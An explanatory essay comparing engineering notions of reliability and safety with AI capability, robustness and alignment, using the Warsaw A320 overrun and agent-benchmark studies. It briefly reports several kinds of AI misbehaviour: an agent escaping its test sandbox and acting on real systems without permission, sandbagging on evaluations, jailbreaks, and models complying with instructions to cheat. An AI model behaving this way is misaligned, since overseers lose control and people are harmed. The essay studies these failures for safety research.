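# Reliability and safety applied to AI: capability, robustness and alignment

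## Reliability and safety in conventional software

Reliability and safety are separate properties of an engineered system. A reliable system consistently meets its requirements, while a safe one does no unacceptable harm. A system can do exactly what its designers specified and still kill someone, or break down every week without hurting anybody. The two properties are easy to confuse because machines that keep breaking down often hurt people. Engineers developed the distinction through work on aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now make a distinction that seems similar, between how well an AI system performs and whether it performs in the service of a harmful goal. Whether the two distinctions are the same depends on what the engineers meant by theirs, and they do not entirely agree.

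### The terms

A requirement is something a system is supposed to do or avoid. For instance, a lift must not move while its doors are open. A specification is the written statement of a system's requirements. It can be wrong because people forget to write a requirement down, or write one that does not fit the situation the machine ends up in. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification is the right one. If the lift's specification omits the rule about doors, a controller that moves the lift with its doors open will pass verification, and only validation could catch the mistake.

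A failure, in the narrow sense, is an event in which a system departs from its specification. Some engineers use the word more broadly, for any departure from what people needed the system to do, and a long-running dispute depends on which definition is used.

Reliability is how consistently a system meets its requirements, over a stated time and under stated conditions. Engineers usually put a number on it. If T is the time to the first failure, the reliability over a period t is the probability that T is longer than t:

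R(t) = P(T > t)

For a part that fails at a constant average rate λ, reliability over a time t is R(t) = e^(−λt), and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. A pump that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-hour job. Reliability depends on operating conditions as well as time, so a figure for clean water is little use to someone pumping mud.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm when conditions around the system are unfavourable. A lift car moving with its doors open is a hazard even when nobody is standing near the gap. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment, a definition that does not refer to a specification. *Critical Systems Engineering*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, similarly relates reliability to failure to perform to specification, and safety to behaviour that directly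 or indirectly threatens human life.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes sharply between reliability and safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she rejected the assumption that accidents will not happen if components do not fail, which she considered one of the most pervasive in engineering. She proposed replacing it with the assumption that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

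Reliability does not guarantee safety. An accident can happen even when every part of a system works as specified, because the specification requires something dangerous in a situation its writers did not foresee, or does not cover that situation. Parts that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, which nobody can establish by certifying the components one at a time.

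A system can be unreliable and still safe if its failures leave it in a harmless state. If a railway signal turns red whenever it has a fault, doubling the number of faults would cause more delays but no more danger. Engineers apply the same principle to spacecraft, whose computers respond to faults by entering a "safe mode" that keeps only power and communications running. This interrupts scientific work but preserves the spacecraft.

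Safety does not always require reliability, as Leveson points out, but in some systems it nearly does. An airliner at cruising altitude has no harmless state to switch to when something fails, so the reliability of its engines and controls is nearly a condition of its safety.

Leveson has also criticised theories of organisations for confusing reliability with safety. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) examines two schools that had debated whether accidents are inevitable in complex systems, and lists this confusion among the weaknesses it identifies.

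### Why software makes the gap wide

Reliability engineering developed around parts that wear out, such as bearings and seals, and a constant failure rate describes a large population of such parts reasonably well. Code does not wear out, so given the same inputs and internal state, a program ordinarily behaves the same way in its ten-thousandth hour as in its first. When it does something dangerous, the cause may well have been present since delivery but had no effect until certain circumstances arose.

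This makes duplication, one of the standard remedies for failure, ineffective against software faults. Two pumps that each have a 1% chance of failing, independently of one another, have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing together. But when two computers run the same program, an input that makes one copy fail makes the other fail too. Lorraine Prokop, an engineer at NASA, discusses this problem in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, her survey of aerospace software incidents. She also cites an experiment by Brilliant and others in which separate programs written from one specification failed together substantially more often than chance would predict. She advises that a backup meant to be different should start from different requirements and stay independent through verification.

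The survey covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in spacecraft, aircraft and launch vehicles. In 85% the software produced wrong output; in the rest it stopped. Only 16% involved what Prokop considered traditional programming errors, and none came from a compiler, a programming language or an operating system. In 40% the necessary code was missing because nobody had anticipated the situation or written a requirement for it. One of these was the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose software misread a signal as touchdown and shut the landing engine down early.

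The 40% figure calls for caution because Prokop's team arrived at it by asking whether added code could have averted each incident, and it is easy to answer yes in hindsight. Prokop acknowledges this, giving the example of a group of F-22 fighters whose software ran into trouble at the international date line in 2007. Perhaps someone should have written a requirement that calculations must allow for crossing the date line, but she suspects a realistic flight test was more likely to find the problem. The pattern does appear elsewhere, though. NASA (2013) described an internal review that traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, rather than to coding errors.

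*Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993), the classic study in this area, examined errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. For each error, she asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what flaw in the development process had made that mistake more likely.

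The most common fault in the program itself was a function that was present but behaved incorrectly, which accounted for 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. In other cases the program lacked an operation it needed, often a check that incoming data was reasonable. Some faults were wrong values in a condition or a limit, and these were particularly dangerous, since 73% of them were safety-related. The rest were interface faults, where the software interacted incorrectly with another component.

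Lutz traced most of these faults to problems with requirements. Incorrect behaviour, omitted operations and wrong limits all arose mainly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of these kinds. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and much less from confusion within a team. Errors that did not affect safety more often began in the design phase.

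Lutz's figures support Leveson less directly than they might seem to. In about half of the cases the program did not meet its functional requirements, which is a failure in the narrow sense, and testing caught these errors before the software went into service. The figures are therefore evidence that dangerous errors begin early, when people are deciding what the software should do, rather than evidence that flawless programs cause accidents. Lutz draws on Leveson's 1991 list of assumptions that often prove false: that the specification is correct, that developers can realistically predict the environment the software will run in, and that they can specify the software's correct behaviour for all possible circumstances.

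The accident record has gaps. Leveson reviewed the official reports on spacecraft losses and found that in several cases investigators had implicated the software but never examined how it was developed. A case with a detailed public reconstruction is therefore worth following closely.

### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 carrying 70 people from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. The pilot in command died in the impact and a passenger died in the smoke. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) reconstructs the landing second by second from the flight recorders.

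An A320 has three ways of slowing down on the ground. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. The third is the wheel brakes. Spoilers at full extension or reversers at full power could bring down an aircraft that was still flying, so the software kept both locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft had landed. The conditions were these:

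- The ground spoilers would extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were under compression, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main gears were under compression.

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The crew could not override the lock, even in an emergency.

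Other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, on the approach. The pilots added speed, as their manual advised, and banked right to counter a crosswind. The right main gear therefore touched down first, and the aircraft was going so fast that its wings still carried much of its weight. The left gear did not register contact for another nine seconds.

| Time (UTC) | Distance past start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
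|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear touches |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear registers contact |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers reach full extension |
| 15:34:00 | 1,756 m | 144 knots | Reversers begin to move |
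| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reverse thrust reaches its maximum |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The pilot had tried the wheel brakes straight after the first contact, but they did not work. They began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down, once the wheels had spun up. The Main Commission gave two different accounts of the speed the wheels had to reach. The tyres were also aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water, and three of the four main tyres had worn treads.

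The aircraft covered about 755 metres during the nine-second delay, and the Main Commission estimated that it would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. If the aircraft had braked from first contact at the deceleration it later achieved, it would have stopped in roughly 1,800 to 2,000 metres, depending on how the figures are averaged. It had 2,030 metres of runway ahead, so on this crude estimate an immediate response would just about have kept it on the runway. The estimate is probably optimistic, because wheels grip badly when they carry little weight.

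The logic was one of several causes. The Main Commission mainly blamed "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew", and named the design of the braking system and gaps in the operating manual as further influences. At 50 feet the aircraft was flying at almost 159 knots, against a recommended minimum of 130 for its weight. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the operating limit of 10. The last wind report from the tower was out of date, but a cockpit display showed the true wind and the crew did not act on it. They could also have abandoned the landing, even after first touching the runway. The manual gave a landing distance of 1,964 metres for an ordinary approach speed, a 10-knot tailwind and 6 millimetres of water on the runway, which would have left more than 800 metres to spare. It also allowed pilots up to 20 knots of extra speed in windshear, but gave them no method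 for working out how much more runway they would then need.

The braking logic still illustrates Leveson's point clearly, because nothing in it broke. The Main Commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers deployed when their conditions were met. A second computer running the same rule would have waited the same nine seconds. The rule was itself a safety measure. It guarded against braking devices opening in flight, but it exposed the crew to another hazard, being unable to slow the aircraft on the runway. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

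### The rival view: safety as a kind of reliability

In dependability theory, a different tradition, the two properties are more closely related. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the theory's standard vocabulary. Dependability is the general concept, and reliability, availability, safety, integrity and maintainability are special cases of it. Reliability is the continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment.

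On this scheme one can read safety as reliability with respect to catastrophic failures. Set aside the failures that merely annoy, count only those whose harm is out of all proportion to the benefit of normal operation, and ask how long the system runs without one. If T is the time to the first failure of any kind and C the time to the first catastrophic failure, then C can never be earlier than T, because a catastrophic failure is still a failure. It follows that

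P(C > t) ≥ P(T > t)

A highly reliable system must then be at least as safe as it is reliable. Leveson is still right that reliability is not necessary for safety, since a system can fail often without causing harm. But her claim that reliability is not sufficient for safety appears to be false.

*Dependability and its Threats*, a conference presentation by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines a service failure as a departure from the system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do. A specification is only a description of that function. A system that violates its specification therefore fails, and so does one that follows a specification that describes the function badly.

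At Warsaw, the function of the braking system was to help stop the aircraft once it was on the runway. The specification described "on the runway" as weight on both main gears or, for the spoilers alone, fast-turning wheels on both, which did not cover a fast landing on one leg in the rain. Dependability theorists can call the nine-second delay a catastrophic service failure, because they judge failure against what was needed. Leveson, who judges it against the specification, can say that the logic was reliable and the aircraft unsafe. Both agree on the facts of the landing and on the remedy, which is to correct the requirement.

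Engineers can measure failure against the specification or against what was needed, and both choices have drawbacks. If they use the specification, they can estimate reliability before anyone flies by counting failures in tests, but a system with an excellent figure may still cause deaths. If they use need, reliability covers what people care about, but they can't measure it without first settling what was needed. In the Warsaw case that was easy to settle, at least after the accident.

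It is often harder to decide whether an accident counts as a software failure, and this uncertainty affects the statistics. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* (2024), a review of more than two dozen mishaps, observes that the software mostly does what its specification requires, but in a situation for which the specification is wrong. It then asks whether that is a software failure, a design fault, both or neither. The review found no commonly accepted classification. The studies it collected attribute between 3% and 33% of spaceflight failures to software, with most near 10%, and many such analyses don't record why an accident was counted or excluded. Leveson's narrower usage at least makes it possible to say that a system met its specification and that the specification was bad.

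The software on the A320 and on Galileo consisted of instructions that people wrote. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very large set of numbers that no programmer chooses one by one. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs score better against examples, ratings or rewards. The model learns much of its standard of behaviour this way, without anyone writing it down. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

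## Capability, reliability, robustness and alignment in AI systems

An AI system can fall short in several ways that call for different remedies. Researchers use four terms to tell them apart:

- Capability is what an AI system can do when it is trying to do it and conditions are good.
- Reliability means the same as in engineering: how consistently a system meets its requirements under stated conditions.
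- Robustness is how well a property of a system, such as its skill or its goal, survives unfamiliar or hostile conditions.
- Alignment is the match between what an AI system tries to do and what somebody wants, whether that is its developers, its users or people in general.

Much of the recent evidence comes from agents. An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM) trained on huge amounts of text, connected to tools such as a web browser or a database so that it can carry out a task in many steps. An agent that handles refund requests for an airline is capable if it can work out how much the airline owes a passenger and pay it. It is reliable if it does so for every ordinary request, and robust if it still does so when the database times out or a fraudster tries to trick it. Alignment depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. If it has learned to pay out as little as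 possible, it may be skilled at turning down valid claims and do so consistently, even in unusual conditions. It would then be misaligned with the passengers' interests, though perhaps not with the airline's.

### One success and repeated success

An agent that can do a task will not necessarily do it every time. Suppose it has a probability p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent. The probability that it succeeds at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the probability that it succeeds on all of them is p^k. With p = 0.9 and k = 8:

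At least one success: 1 − 0.1^8 = 0.99999999

Eight successes: 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

The agent is almost certain to succeed once, but it has only a 43% chance of getting through eight such tasks without a mistake.

Researchers write the probability of at least one success in k tries as pass@k and the probability of success in all k tries as pass^k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on models that write code, and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses "capability" to mean at least one success in three tries and "reliability" to mean success in all three. Its reliability scores are lower than its capability scores by a factor of two to three.

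Pass@k is only a rough measure of capability. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin will be right at least once in eight tries 99.6% of the time, so the measure means little where luck alone can produce a success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also points out that pass@k measures a model's current performance, and neither predicts nor limits its performance after more training. A model can also score low by deliberately underperforming. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for tests that still work when a model recognises a test and understates its harmful capabilities (sandbagging).

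Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the gap between capability and reliability on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each agent talked to a simulated customer and worked with a company's databases. Software checked the final state of the databases, so a wrong or unnecessary change counted as a failure even if the agent's reply sounded fine. Each agent tried every task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, succeeded on 52% of its tries. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% all 20 times.

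Claude Opus 5 had the best single-try score, 66.5%, and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about 0.03% of them, so its successes must have been concentrated on tasks it nearly always got right. Kimi-K3 was nine points behind on single tries, at 57.4%, but 30 points behind on all 20, at 17.6%. The 43% calculated above is for an agent with a 90% chance of success on one particular task. Leaving luck aside, an agent that averages 90% across many tasks could succeed eight times out of eight on anywhere from 43% of them, if all were equally hard, to 90%, if it always succeeded on nine tasks in ten and always failed on the tenth.

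### Conditions that nobody tested

In the comments under his essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist at an engineering firm, uses the example of a car to distinguish reliability from robustness. The car is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track. In cold rain, which nobody designed or tested it for, its reliability might be 10%, or zero.

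Byrnes was replying to a reader who wanted engineers to aim for 99.99% success from LLMs on narrow tasks. He is willing to believe that engineers can achieve this, but he thinks LLMs are much stronger on reliability than on robustness. His evidence is that nobody has built an LLM that withstands every jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model break its developers' rules). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition in which people found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial models, but adds that developers have made such attacks much more laborious.

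The boundary between reliability and robustness depends on which conditions have been specified. A car that skids in cold rain is unreliable if its specification covers such weather, but lacks robustness if the specification covers only the track. A car maker can list the conditions a car should handle, but an AI agent may meet web pages, tools and requests that nobody thought of. That is one reason AI researchers often treat robustness as part of reliability.

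They also use the word "robustness" for three different things:

- Tolerance of faults and rewording. A robust agent copes when a tool stops responding, and treats "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request.
- Resistance to hostile inputs. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that the agent will read. Attackers look for the weakest point, so a good average over ordinary variations is little comfort.
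- A goal that stays the same in new situations. Experiments have shown that a system can keep its skills in an unfamiliar setting while using them for a goal its designers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

A system can be robust in one of these ways but not in the others. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, conclude that safety often requires robustness but that robustness does not guarantee safety, because an agent can be robustly competent and still pursue an unintended objective. For example, the refund agent that learned to avoid paying would do more damage if it also learned to cope with outages.

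### Alignment with what?

Suppose a manager who wants to free up space tells an agent to delete every file more than five years old. An agent aligned with her instructions deletes them all, including the deeds to the building, while one aligned with her intentions keeps the deeds. If she instead wants to destroy evidence before a trial, deleting the files fits both her instructions and her intentions, and only an agent aligned with broader values would refuse.

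The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives a longer list of possible targets for alignment, including the preferences people reveal through their behaviour and those they would have if they were rational and informed. A system can observe revealed preferences, but they cover only choices people have actually faced, and they may reflect entrenched discrimination. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) uses the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, to illustrate the problem with a machine that takes instructions literally. Intentions and preferences can also be misinformed, irrational or unethical, so aligning a system with them instead does not remove the difficulty.

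There is also disagreement about whether alignment includes competence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano excluded it in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), calling an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition concerns A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake and is still aligned. Teaching A more about H's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. The definition stops working at very low levels of ability, because an assistant that cannot recognise H is hardly trying to do what H wants.

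Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, found three ideals of alignment in the research literature. One, task reliability, makes alignment almost the same as competence, because a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the best possible. Another, social judiciousness, concerns whether a system, in the setting where people use it, creates or worsens harmful social trends. The third, takeover avoidance, concerns future systems that might pursue goals contrary to human interests and escape human control.

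These ideals can conflict in practice. Researchers who worry about harm from incompetence will welcome a method that makes models state fewer falsehoods. Jha and colleagues note that the same method also makes a misaligned model more competent, so researchers who worry about takeover may object to it unless it comes with specific countermeasures.

Whether a capable, dependable system can have a bad goal depends on how alignment is defined. Under Christiano's definition it can, since motives and abilities can vary separately. If alignment simply means doing tasks well, such a system is close to a contradiction. Christiano's definition is therefore more useful for a comparison with safety engineering, but it is hard to apply. He called it extremely imprecise and warned against assuming that a system's motive is whatever its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, he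 observed, but it would be wrong to say that humans are motivated to reproduce as much as possible.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that much current research uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as a working definition of alignment, because scientists know little about what coherent goals, if any, today's models have. Researchers can observe behaviour, but a single act does not reveal the reason for it. If a system buys apples when the user intended something else, the purchase alone does not show whether the system made a mistake or was pursuing a different goal.

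### Measuring the reliability of agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure reliability separately from capability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and excluded another 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

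Each agent attempted each task five times, with deliberate randomness in its choice of words switched off where the provider allowed it. The team also reworded every task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered the format of data. They asked the agents how confident they were, and had a language model judge whether they had broken rules such as checking a customer's identity. From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions:

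| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faulty tools, changed formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined measure, the Brier score |
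| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, but agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another run. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many remained sensitive to changes in wording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Recent leading models broke rules markedly less often than older ones, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

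The measure of outcome consistency needs care. If T is the number of tasks and p the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a given task, it is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, p(1 − p), which can't exceed 1/4. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or never, 0.36 if it succeeds four times or once, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times or twice.

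An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent. If it declined every request and put its own chance of success at zero, it would also get a perfect Brier score, and a perfect compliance score for breaking no rules. It would still not be reliable in the ordinary sense. The formula measures repeatability, and Rabanser and colleagues deliberately chose it so that the consistency score would not depend on accuracy. The score is informative alongside accuracy. Of two agents that each succeed 60% of the time, one may always fail on the same 40% of tasks, which its owner can learn not to give it. The other may fail at random on any task, which makes it much harder to use safely.

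The formula also makes it harder to interpret the finding that reliability has hardly improved. As an agent goes from always failing at a task to always succeeding, its outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0 and then rises back to 1, so a model can become less consistent while becoming more capable. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so it probably doesn't explain the whole plateau. Still, the rate of success on all 20 of 20 tries, which Li and colleagues reported, is easier to interpret because failure never raises it.

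Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is distinct from capability in existing agents, since two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent capable enough to never make mistakes would also be reliable, because it would be perfectly consistent and could be fully confident every time. Existing agents are far from that point on realistic tasks.

Their treatment of safety is unusual. They count it as a dimension of reliability but leave it out of the overall score, which averages only consistency, predictability and robustness. The safety score is

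S = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity given a violation)

Serious violations are rare, so an average over all four dimensions could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. The team therefore treats any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit, which good scores elsewhere cannot offset. This is close to Leveson's position in practice, even though the team groups safety with reliability, as the dependability theorists do. But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits minor violations (0.25) in 4% of tasks.

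The study's definition of safety is also narrow. It covers the severity of what goes wrong during ordinary tasks, and excludes deliberate attacks and alignment with human values. The team concedes that an agent could score well on consistency, robustness and calibration but still have goals that conflict with what its user wants. None of the twelve metrics measures an agent's goals, so a bad goal would affect the scores only if it made the agent fail a task, behave erratically or break one of the listed rules.

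### A broader definition of reliability

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, begin by defining reliability as engineers do, in terms of a system's intended function. They add that a claim of reliability needs documented evidence, which may no longer hold whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. In their view, average accuracy on a benchmark measures only capability.

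They keep the four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues proposed and add two. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is whether people can audit and constrain the system over time. They also define failure much more broadly, to include unauthorised actions, breaches of privacy and unsafe use of tools, even when the agent completes its task. A correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning also counts as a failure. But an agent that notices it lacks support for a conclusion, and declines to answer or asks a human to take over, has behaved reliably, even though most benchmarks would mark that as a failed task.

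One incident can involve failures at four levels. Pan and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in which an agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The open network path was a fault in a technical component. The agent continued past the intended boundary, a failure in its cycle of planning, acting and checking. It then affected real systems without permission, a failure of conduct. The testers had supervised the environment too weakly, a failure of governance.

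By this standard, an agent that always fails is unreliable, and so is one that exceeds its permissions to pursue its own goal. The definition therefore counts many cases of misalignment as reliability failures, much as dependability theory treats a bad specification as a source of failure. But the definition still depends on someone stating the intended function and the limits correctly. If a company intends its agent to wear customers down until they abandon valid claims, an agent that does this within its permissions may count as reliable.

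The broader definition is also harder to measure. A failure rate needs a denominator, such as miles driven, hours worked or tool calls made, and operators of AI systems rarely record one. The paper's worked cases therefore come from self-driving cars and other conventional machine learning, where such records or controlled tests exist, rather than from LLM agents.

### Provisional counterparts

Engineers' terms carry over to AI to some extent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* organises research on building AI systems around specification, validation, design and verification. It places the problem of chatbots that learn to pander to users, because their developers trained them to win approval, under specification and validation. Such a chatbot may do very well by the measure its developers chose, and the fault lies in their choice of measure. Alignment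 with intentions is therefore the closest AI counterpart to having the right requirements, though each of the pairings below is loose.

| Engineering property | Nearest AI term | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance to specification | Reliability, given enough capability | A benchmark specifies only a small part of what people expect from an agent |
| Tolerance of unexpected conditions | Robustness | The AI term also covers a goal that stays the same in new situations |
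| Correctness of requirements | Alignment with intentions or broader values | A model learns much of its standard of behaviour, so a correct written objective may not be enough |
| Freedom from harm | Safety | An aligned system can still do harm by mistake, or because the person it serves wants something harmful |

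## A dependable system with a harmful objective

If alignment is the AI counterpart of having the right requirements, an AI system that is very good at pursuing a bad goal should resemble software that faithfully follows a bad specification. As an argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. Reliability is conformance to a requirement.
2. A requirement can be harmful.
3. An AI system's objective plays the part of a requirement.
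4. So a capable system that dependably pursues a harmful objective is reliable and unsafe.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is Leveson's definition of reliability. Leveson points out that, under this definition, a system cannot fail if nobody has specified or assumed any requirements for it. Dependability theorists, who count a bad specification as a source of failure, would usually call a system with a harmful objective unreliable as well as unsafe. The argument therefore needs Leveson's narrower definition, and its conclusion depends partly on how the word "reliability" is used.

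Premise 2 is the easiest of the three to defend. Leveson describes a chemical plant that very reliably makes chemicals while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. She distinguishes requirements, which come from the plant's purpose, from constraints, which limit how it may achieve that purpose. So a system's instructions can be harmful because its purpose is bad, as with software for defrauding pensioners, or because its purpose is fine but someone left out a constraint. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson wrote that she had seen hundreds of software-related accidents in 40 years, and that none involved faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. People can easily call requirements incomplete after an accident, so her claim is as open to hindsight as Prokop's 40% figure. But premise 2 holds as long as harmful requirements are possible.

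Premise 3 is much weaker. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo glossary for a software course, includes Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's definition of a requirement as a property that expresses the customer's desires. A requirement describes the world as people want the machine to make it. An AI system's own objective is a fact about the machine, and people judge the machine by what they want from it. Suppose a company hires an accountant to keep its books, and she sets out to embezzle from it. Even if she steals flawlessly every month, stealing is not what she was hired to do, and nobody would call her a reliable accountant.

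The strongest objection to the analogy is that a system fails to meet its actual requirements if it pursues, at their expense, an objective that nobody required. That makes it unreliable and unsafe, so it is not an example of a dependable system with a harmful objective.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's objective is. Engineers can read a requirement before the machine exists, whereas they may have to infer an objective from what the machine does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. Let π be an agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation. Let R be its reward function, a score for how much it wants each thing, and p its planner, the procedure that turns wants into actions. Then

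π = p(R)

An observer sees only the system's behaviour, π. For any reward function R, some planner produces that behaviour, such as one that ignores R and always outputs π. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do their opposites, −p and −R. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be a terrible player trying to win or a brilliant one trying to lose.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the opposite pair is about as simple as the sensible one, and that some absurd pairs are simpler still. An observer therefore has to add assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable mistake. Their paper is about inferring human preferences, but the basic result holds for any policy.

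Such assumptions are easy to make about animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good guesses at what an animal wants, while researchers disagree about which drives language models have, if any. Objectives are also hard to infer when an agent lacks skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studied an agent finding its way around a grid, warns that an agent that consistently fails to reach a goal may still be pursuing it. Developers have evidence besides behaviour, since they know how they trained a model and can examine its internals. The proof therefore shows only that nobody can infer AI systems' objectives from behaviour alone, not that the systems have none.

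Premise 3 is more plausible when the objective came from a person. "Harmful objective" covers three situations: a user asks for harm, a developer sets an objective that has harmful effects, or the system acquires an objective that nobody chose. The analogy fits a developer's bad objective best. It fits a user's harmful request if the request counts as the requirement, and it fits poorly when nobody chose the objective.

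Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts the harms of AI differently, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.) A user's harmful request is misuse, and an objective that nobody chose is misalignment. A developer's badly chosen objective has no separate category and would presumably fall under mistakes or structural risks. According to the paper, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work well against mistakes, which are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. If so, the engineering analogy may fit mistakes better than it fits the two more dangerous categories.

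### When a user asks for harm

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people could earn more by lying. Participants rolled a die in private and earned as many cents as the number they reported. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report for them. GPT-4 and a separate group of 975 people then acted as the agents. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied, while about half of the human agents refused, even though they were paid to obey. Three other models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also complied far more than people did. All four models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

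If the requirement is to follow the instruction, the machines were the more reliable agents and the less safe ones, as the argument predicts. But they probably failed to meet the requirements of the companies that made them, because those companies presumably did not want their models to help people cheat for money.

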